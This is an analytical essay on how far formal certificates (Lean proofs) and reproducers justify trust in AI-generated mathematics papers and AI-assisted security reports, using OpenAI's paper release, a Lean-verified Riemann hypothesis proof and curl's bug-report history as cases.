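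OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it.

If 45% of the 722 papers had code, about 397 did not, and three withdrawals out of 397 is 0.76%. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) give a lower count of 162 machine-verified papers in *The Industrialization of Noise*. That would leave 560 unverified papers and a rate of 0.54%. The known error rate among the uncertified papers is therefore below 1% on either count.

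The true rate could be much higher, because this one includes only errors that someone found and OpenAI considered serious enough to withdraw the paper. Few specialists can follow any given paper, and a paper that nobody has read closely counts as correct. By 10 October, 14 other papers had needed repairs. If all 14 lacked Lean code, 17 of the 397 uncertified papers, or 4.3%, would have a known flaw. The share of false theorems could be lower than the share of faulty papers.

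The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with code were more reliable. None of the withdrawn papers had code, but neither did 55% of the 722 papers, so three picked at random would all have lacked it about one time in six. The evidence is weaker still because a single error caused all three withdrawals, which makes them closer to one event than to three. A better reason to trust the papers with code more is that Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

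We also can't tell from the count how likely an uncertified paper is to be correct. The earlier example with Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.69, assuming that 80% of all the claims were true. That figure would be about right if a third of the uncertified papers are wrong, but far too low if only 1% are. A random audit of 60 of the 397 papers would help to settle this, but nobody seems to have done one.

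### How people treated papers with and without code

There seem to be no published figures on how often mathematicians have read, checked or cited the papers in either group, and two months is too short for citation counts to be informative. The available evidence comes from what a few individuals did.

The day after the release, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compiled a reader's guide, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). It groups 188 papers on theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related subjects into 103 families and puts a badge on each family that has Lean code. Fortnow repeated OpenAI's warning about the families without Lean code but still listed them, so he treated the certificate as information about a paper, not a condition for including it.

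Experts did not automatically accept the papers with code either. Many of Buzzard's tests were still outstanding in mid-November, although he wrote on Xena that he had no reason to expect any of them to fail. Both groups of papers were therefore still partly unchecked, but checking a paper with code requires compiling the code and comparing two statements, while checking one without code requires reading the whole proof.

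Some authors now apply the stricter standard to themselves. In September the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced progress on the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), he published three results with Lean-verified proofs and held back a fourth, on a version of the equations with weaker friction, because its Lean verification had not finished. If the fourth result was correct, other mathematicians had to wait for a true claim that Buckmaster presumably already thought likely. Waiting was probably sensible, because a short delay does little harm and an error in a famous problem can badly damage a reputation. But a study of readers' reactions would miss this effect of the demand for certificates, because readers cannot discount a claim they have not seen.

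### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would normally meet strong disbelief. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November, the day after his employer, Anthropic, went public. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that people questioned both the proof and the motive for releasing it then, and that prediction markets were divided. Alpöge admitted that the timing was terrible but denied a commercial motive.

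Alpöge released a four-page note, which did not contain the proof, and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A version in ordinary language existed, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

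The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library, and the organisation that develops Lean both endorsed the statement. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file, which records the proof and contains no program that could tamper with the checkers. Lean's kernel and several other checkers had accepted this file, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. The code had passed all of Buzzard's tests for AI-written Lean code.

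Such an unlikely claim warranted this much checking. Suppose that one in 1,000 claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right. If, as in the earlier example of a surprising claim, one true claim in ten and one false claim in 1,000 receive a certificate, a certificate would raise the probability from 0.1% to only about 9%. To reach 99%, the chance of certifying a false claim would have to be about one in a million. A single run of one kernel might not justify assuming a rate that low, but many runs of separately written checkers plausibly could. Alpöge is also a professional number theorist, so the probability that his claim was right should have been set above one in 1,000 even before any checking.

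#### The people who had already checked the statement

The checks could be quick because other people had settled, long before the proof existed, what it had to establish. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article published 16 months before Alpöge's release, described Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Referees had therefore reviewed a description of the statement, though no journal referee reviewed the proof.

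That earlier work had dealt with a problem in stating the hypothesis, which concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Zeta has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. If Lean's value at 1 had been zero, the first version of the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Fukui describes how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed this, and how Loeffler and Stoll then showed that the value is about −0.98. The current statement excludes the point 1.

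Most claims have no such statement prepared in advance. When an AI system writes both the statement and the proof, as in much of OpenAI's release, a reader has to do this work afterwards.

#### What a certificate replaced

The history of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, suggests what might have happened without Lean. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, the referees worked on it for years and said they were only "99% certain" of the proof because they could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with a caveat. Hales and his collaborators finished a formal proof in 2014, which confirmed that the original claim was true.

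The Kepler referees do not seem to have discounted the claim too much, since 99% is a high probability for a proof they could not fully check. The missing certificate mainly delayed acceptance. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture also won acceptance without a formal certificate, after other mathematicians spent years writing out and checking the details. Mathematicians can come to believe an uncertified proof, but they need people who can read it, and nobody could have read Alpöge's 250,000 pages in the same way.

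The speed of the Riemann checks may also have depended on who released the proof. A kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the code, but people choose which code to check. Fukui doubts that this case can show whether dozens of people would have run an unknown author's proof overnight on their computers. If not, an outsider's certified proof could go unchecked for months, and everyone else would have little way to tell it from an uncertified one.

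### The magic-square paper

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had already tested how mathematicians treat an outsider. In 2026 he sent a number theory journal a long paper on a famous problem about magic squares, which are grids of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. He claimed to have proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers.

The journal returned Fukui's paper without a full review. The reviewer had not looked for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this result almost always contain a subtle mistake, that few number theorists would agree to search for it, and that this paper was unlikely to be an exception. The reviewer said that if Fukui believed the argument, he should formalise it in Lean with the help of AI coding agents and publish the formal proof before submitting the paper anywhere.

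Fukui had never written any Lean, but he took the advice and spent several months on it. His argument was split into cases by how many different primes of a certain kind divide the entries. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes, but the step to three or more failed. He needed to show that a certain expression never equals a square number, but he had shown only that it is not the square of another algebraic expression, which does not imply this. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but when t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

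Fukui found this mistake when he had to write down exactly what the last step assumed and saw that his 60 pages contained no proof of it. Lean did not point it out as a referee might have, but it did confirm that the theorem follows if the missing claim is true. The theorem remains unresolved, because the gap does not show that such a magic square exists. Anyone who wants to continue can start from the missing claim instead of from the beginning of the proof.

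The reviewer was right to doubt Fukui's proof, mostly because of the record of failed attempts and only slightly because it had no certificate. Suppose that, based on that record, 1% of papers claiming to solve this problem are correct, and that half the authors with a correct proof could formalise it. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a Lean proof lowers the probability that the paper is correct from 1% to about 0.5%. The doubt would have been justified even if the proof had turned out to be correct, because the reviewer had to judge it before anyone knew.

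The decision to return the paper was also reasonable. A full review would have taken weeks of a specialist's time, with a small chance of success. The advice was much better than a plain refusal because it gave Fukui a way to overturn the verdict through his own work, without having to persuade anybody to read the paper. The same advice would have been less fair to an author in a field that Lean's libraries barely cover, who might have a correct proof and no practical way to formalise it.

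One case can't show how often such rejections are right, especially when the only account comes from the author. Journals also returned other papers by Fukui that year, sometimes citing poor readability, unsuitable subject matter or a suspicion that AI had written the text. He accepts that some of these criticisms were fair but notes that none involved checking the mathematics. A suspicion of AI writing is a weaker reason to doubt a proof than a long record of failed proofs of the same theorem, and it becomes weaker as AI systems improve.

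### What mathematicians asked AI companies to do

The reviewer's advice resembles what a group of mathematicians recommended for AI companies on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release. The group, AGMAI, is an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. It had asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release a large number of results that the company had announced without details. More than 600 people replied, and "a clear plurality" of them, which could be less than half, supported the recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). Those who replied may also have stronger views than other mathematicians.

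According to AGMAI, a paper that a responsible mathematician fully understands should follow the usual path of a preprint, peer review and talks, with no formal proof required. If nobody yet understands the paper, the company should formalise the proof "as far as possible" and include a challenge file, so that others can compare the certified statement with the intended one.

AGMAI asks for a formal certificate mainly where the usual evidence is missing. When a mathematician signs a paper, readers know that someone competent has followed the argument and will answer for mistakes. A paper that an AI system wrote and nobody has understood lacks this evidence. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had warned in June that AI systems can write wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. If polished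 writing no longer indicates a careful author, it is reasonable to trust an unsigned AI paper less than a human paper that reads equally well.

Where formalising a paper would cause too much delay, the recommendations allow the company to release it without a certificate and state how far the formalisation has got, for example that it relies on standard results not yet in Lean. Readers then don't have to treat the paper as either certified or false. AGMAI also wants companies to report how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve, and to explain how they chose the problems. These figures would help readers estimate p, the probability that a claim is true before any certificate arrives.

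OpenAI says it drew on this advice. It published statistics on the problems its model attempted, along with ten summaries of the model's reasoning. But it released more than half of the papers without Lean code. It also used its own repository, although AGMAI wanted one that no AI company controls.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the AI proofs of 2026 even when a certificate left little doubt that they were correct. Fukui's list of what journals expect from a referee helps to explain why. A referee judges whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters and whether others can understand it. The referee also influences who gets the credit. Lean settles the first question and helps with the second, but a mathematician can be satisfied on both and still think the paper has little value.

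In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes claims that have passed Lean but calls doing so an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. He objects to people calling OpenAI's problems "solved" on the day the papers appeared.

Friedman uses scepticism as a way to learn, and he can be sceptical of a claim without thinking it improbable. He recalls that his teachers challenged his proofs even when they probably believed the results. He also borrows an example from the writer David Bessis, in which trying and failing to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points shows why two is the limit. Being told that Lean had verified this fact would give someone equally good reason to believe it, but would not show them why it is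 true. Friedman might therefore answer no if asked in a survey whether he "accepts" a certified theorem, even if he thought it almost certainly true.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. Readers can in principle check an ordinary proof without taking anybody's word. Alpöge's proof meets part of this standard, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks. But they would still have to trust the software, and would be no closer to knowing why the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede also say that formal proofs do not rule out error, but their main complaint does not depend on this.

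#### The objections of DeMillo and Lipton

The sharpest criticism comes from DeMillo and Lipton, who argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using its proof. They call OpenAI's release industrial pollution and summarise their view as "correctness is not comprehension". Only the last of the three parts of their argument is purely about comprehension.

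Some mathematicians ask who checks the definitions in an AI proof. By Euler's formula, a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. This fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the result is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to define exactly which solids the formula covers. An AI system could similarly prove a theorem about the wrong objects. They also ask who checks the proof checker, citing the bugs that AI systems found in Lean's kernel during the summer.

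Both are good reasons to examine a certificate, but not to dismiss all certificates. The Riemann checks addressed both by using a statement that experts had vetted in advance and several separate checkers. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report *FAILED*". Lean had accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September and accepted the Riemann proof in November.

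Their last objection is that even a correct proof is of little use if nobody can read it. Mathematicians value proofs partly because they can reuse the ideas elsewhere, and a verdict of "verified" contains none of them. This is a strong objection, but it does not apply to every AI proof. Ben Green, for example, could follow the eight-page proof about Landau-Siegel zeros well enough to shorten it.

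The Riemann proof is slowly becoming easier to read. Fukui reports that on 25 November other people released a rewritten version of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original, and that six kernels had accepted it by the next day. A 265-page guide explains the argument for the zeta function but assumes 13 of the necessary facts. Three mathematicians have proposed a large online collaboration, partly to produce a proof that people can read. Fukui calls the remaining work an "understanding debt". The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to explanations of the new ideas, so on this point they want much the same thing as the critics.

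DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. Any company could do this, because the society accepts almost any reasonable abstract. The questions would be a good test of whether somebody can explain the proof, but they would do little to show whether it is correct, because no audience could find one bad step among millions of lines during a talk.

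Mathematicians also have limited attention. A number theorist may think that an uncertified paper has a 95% chance of being correct and still decline to spend a month on it, because another problem looks more fruitful. Low readership would therefore be weak evidence that mathematicians disbelieve OpenAI's uncertified papers. A mathematician who values understanding may also prefer a short, clear proof without Lean code to a certified proof that nobody can follow.

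Even the Riemann proof has to wait for the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize, whose rules require publication, at least two years of public scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui thinks these rules suit a time when nobody could check correctness directly. The delay doesn't mean that anyone at the institute doubts the proof, and people may need about two years to understand it.

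## How software maintainers receive AI reports of security flaws

Maintainers of a widely used program can't spend two years checking a claim that it has a security flaw, because attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. But many such claims can come with a certificate called a reproducer, a file or short program that triggers the flaw when a maintainer runs it. One run is enough to show that a failure can happen, whereas Anthropic's proofs for software libraries had to rule out failures for every input.

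One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet that has an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

### The curl bug bounty

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (bugs an attacker could exploit). Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to the Linux news site LWN. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments.

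The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many reports were "AI slop", which people had generated with a language model and not checked. One report in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a faulty function that did not exist, a crash that never happened and a debugging session that was made up.

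Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that checking a report occupied three or four of the seven members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. If 15% of reports are real, the team spends 10 to 80 person-hours for each vulnerability it confirms. If 5% are real, it spends 30 to 240. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

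Obvious AI slop explains only part of the fall. In July 2025, it made up about 20% of reports, and about 5% of all reports were genuine. If none of the slop was genuine, only about 6% of the remaining reports were. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many reporters whose reports looked human-written.

Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg gave three reasons: AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who seemed keener to find fault than to help. He rejected charging a fee for each report, partly because it would deter some people who had found real flaws.

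### Better reports, and many more of them

The quality of reports soon recovered. By April, curl was confirming 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, although almost all now involved AI. Curl had recently stopped paying for reports, which may have discouraged careless ones. But when someone asked online what curl had changed, Stenberg, writing as bagder, replied that "the tooling changed" and that curl had changed nothing.

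Evidence from other projects supports Stenberg's explanation. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, most of them about ordinary bugs. Among the reports involving AI that maintainers had decided on, the share confirmed as valid rose about five percentage points per quarter.

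Curl's problem then became the number of reports. The project received about two a week in the first half of 2025, more than one a day by May 2026, and about ten a day during one week in October. The maintainers accepted no security reports in July 2026 so they could rest. Since 26 October they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, so outsiders can help assess them.

By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Most of the reports of these flaws probably involved AI, since almost every report did by April. The low success rate in 2025 therefore didn't mean curl had few flaws left to find.

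### Whether maintainers dismissed true reports that looked AI-made

The curl project's distrust of AI reports was greatest in 2025. According to Willison (2025), Stenberg announced in May that curl would ask every reporter whether they had used AI, ask more questions of those who said yes, and instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. He added that the project had not yet received a valid report made with AI help.

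That record was weaker evidence than it sounds, because maintainers notice AI most easily when it produces nonsense and may take a good AI-assisted report for human work. By December 2025, all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce had been found with AI-powered tools, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. When the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted by Tsai in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The security company Aisle had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl by October 2026.

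The maintainers evidently accepted many true AI reports even while complaining about AI. But Aisle's staff checked their findings and contributed dozens of changes to curl, which gave them a reputation to support their next report that a stranger with an equally good finding lacked.

Strangers were also more likely to be judged on style. Stenberg's slides from early 2026 list excessive politeness, perfect English and long dashes among the signs of slop. A report of a real flaw could show all of these signs if the writer had used AI to improve their English. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that good writing used to go with careful analysis. Liu and colleagues found no clear link between AI help with writing and a report's validity after accounting for the report's other features. Polished AI prose is therefore a poor reason to believe or dismiss a report.

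No one seems to have published a count of true reports that maintainers rejected because they looked AI-made. A researcher could look for such cases in curl, which has published many rejected reports, by comparing those reports with vulnerabilities that curl confirmed afterwards. Several people often run the same AI tools on curl, so if the team had wrongly dismissed a real flaw, somebody else would probably have reported it later.

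Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that maintainers neglect AI reports. Of the 396 reports in their data about bugs an AI system discovered, maintainers had confirmed about 25% and left 62% undecided, so about two thirds of the decided reports were valid. Maintainers also took 0.93 fewer actions, such as testing the bug or reviewing a fix, on each of these reports than on other reports to the same project in the same quarter.

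This could mean that maintainers discounted the AI's discoveries, but there are other explanations. Nearly all these reports dated from 2026, so maintainers had had less time to decide. The reports were also more complete than others, so maintainers had fewer questions to ask. And AI systems often find bugs that no user has encountered, so a maintainer can fully believe such a report and still fix something else first.

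### Making the reporter do the checking

A rule that requires a working reproducer shifts much of the checking to the reporter. Without it, someone can ask a chatbot for 20 vulnerabilities, send them all in, and leave the maintainers to spend 30 hours or more on them. The rule makes the reporter trigger each flaw before submitting it, which is impossible if the flaw is invented. Maintainers can then run any reproducer they receive in a sandbox, often within minutes.

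Curl already had a similar defence for proposed changes to its code, which must pass about 200 automatic test jobs before anyone spends time on them. In January 2026 Stenberg said this was why AI slop had not become a problem among these changes. People still had to judge the changes that passed, and by October AI-assisted changes of mixed quality had become so common that curl limited each contributor to two open proposals.

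A good reproducer can settle a serious claim quickly. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee sent the curl team a complete demonstration of a flaw, and the team confirmed it within hours. The flaw was the first that curl had rated "high" since 2023.

To test the value of checking bugs before reporting them, Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs. They first made sure that others could reproduce the bugs and that a person took responsibility for each report. By the time the paper appeared, maintainers had accepted 37 reports and rejected only two. The researchers chose which bugs to submit, so their selection may explain part of this success.

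The maintainer has to run the reproducer, because a description of a crash can be invented. Even a working reproducer may not show what its author claims. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the reproducers that Liu and colleagues identified as AI-made, compared with 5.1% of others, although the AI-made sample was small. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull advises maintainers to ask for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, because a reproducer may work only under conditions that its author set up and that no real system would have.

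#### A demonstrated bug that is not a vulnerability

In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts. The table compares these reports with typical ones from earlier in the year.

| Verdict | Typical reports in 2026 | The 45 findings with reproducers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | About 15% | 11% |
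| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | About 43% | 80% |
| Neither | About 42% | 9% |

The service had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but the maintainers agreed that only five were security problems. A reproducer shows what the program does, but the maintainers have to judge whether that endangers anyone, which depends on how people use the program. They can also change their minds. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided it was just a bug.

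Curl's maintainers had also raised their standard by November and now dismiss more flaws that are unlikely to affect real users. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so the confirmed share depends on the maintainers' standard as well as the quality of the reports.

Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reproducers used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work but now take "just a prompt or two". Requiring one therefore burdens honest reporters less, but it also does less to limit the number of reports. Most of the remaining work is deciding which demonstrated bugs matter, which Stenberg estimates in his slides takes hours to days per issue.

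### Real flaws that are hard to demonstrate

Some real flaws are hard to reproduce. A program may fail only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, perhaps once in a million runs. Another flaw may appear only on hardware or an operating system that the reporter doesn't have. Stenberg says that AI tools can check curl's code for platforms and configurations on which the project can't run its other analysers. Flaws found this way are some of the tools' most useful findings, but a reporter may be unable to demonstrate them.

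Other flaws never produce a visible failure. A program that generates predictable passwords doesn't crash, and each password looks normal. A reviewer can explain the weakness from the code, but a rule that requires a crash would exclude it.

Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that strictly requiring steps to reproduce a bug could reject many true reports. Of the reports that lacked these steps and that maintainers had decided on, 44.6% were valid. Some reporters may have supplied the steps later, and ordinary bugs may differ from security flaws. Reports of bugs that people or AI systems found by reading source code were valid 79% of the time, compared with 45% for bugs found in normal use, so reports of flaws inferred from the code are worth considering.

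Maintainers could keep requiring a demonstration but allow exceptions. A reporter who can't trigger a flaw could identify the faulty code, explain the conditions under which it fails, and say why a demonstration is impractical. The maintainers could then mark the report "unresolved" instead of "invalid". If the fix is simple and safe, they can make it without settling whether an attacker could have used the flaw.

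### Whether the distrust was excessive

Bayes' rule gives a rough answer for curl. The share of reports that were vulnerabilities comes from curl's own figures, while the shares with working reproducers are assumptions. The 2026 column is based on the assumption that reproducers have become common, even for reports of harmless bugs.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports that are vulnerabilities (p) | 5% | 16% |
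| True reports with a working reproducer (c) | 60% | 90% |
| Other reports with a working reproducer (f) | 10% | 40% |
| Warranted belief with a reproducer | 24% | 30% |
| Warranted belief without one | 2.3% | 3.1% |

On these assumptions, strong doubt about a report without a reproducer was justified in both years. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities tripled, but the probability that a report without a reproducer was real hardly rose, because a missing reproducer became stronger evidence against a report as reproducers became easier to make. At a probability of 2.3%, the team would have had to study about 44 such reports to find one vulnerability, which would take at least 65 hours, so it was sensible to ask the reporter for more evidence first.

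A missing reproducer is weaker grounds for doubt when the flaw is hard to trigger. If 20% of true reports of such flaws and 10% of false ones come with a reproducer, its absence should lower a maintainer's belief that the report is true only from 16% to 14%. Lowering it to 3% would be far too sceptical.

Distrusting reports because AI helped make them is harder to defend. This was reasonable in early 2025, when the reports that maintainers could recognise as AI-made were nearly all worthless, but was out of date by December. By October 2026 every recent report to curl involved AI to some extent, so knowing that AI was involved no longer helped maintainers tell true reports from false ones.

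People still advise Stenberg to ignore all AI reports. He refuses because that would leave users exposed to real flaws. The curl team kept reading reports even when their success rate was 5%. If it had rejected every report that involved AI, it would have missed the three vulnerabilities awaiting announcement in December 2025 and the serious one that Anthropic reported the following September, unless someone found them another way.
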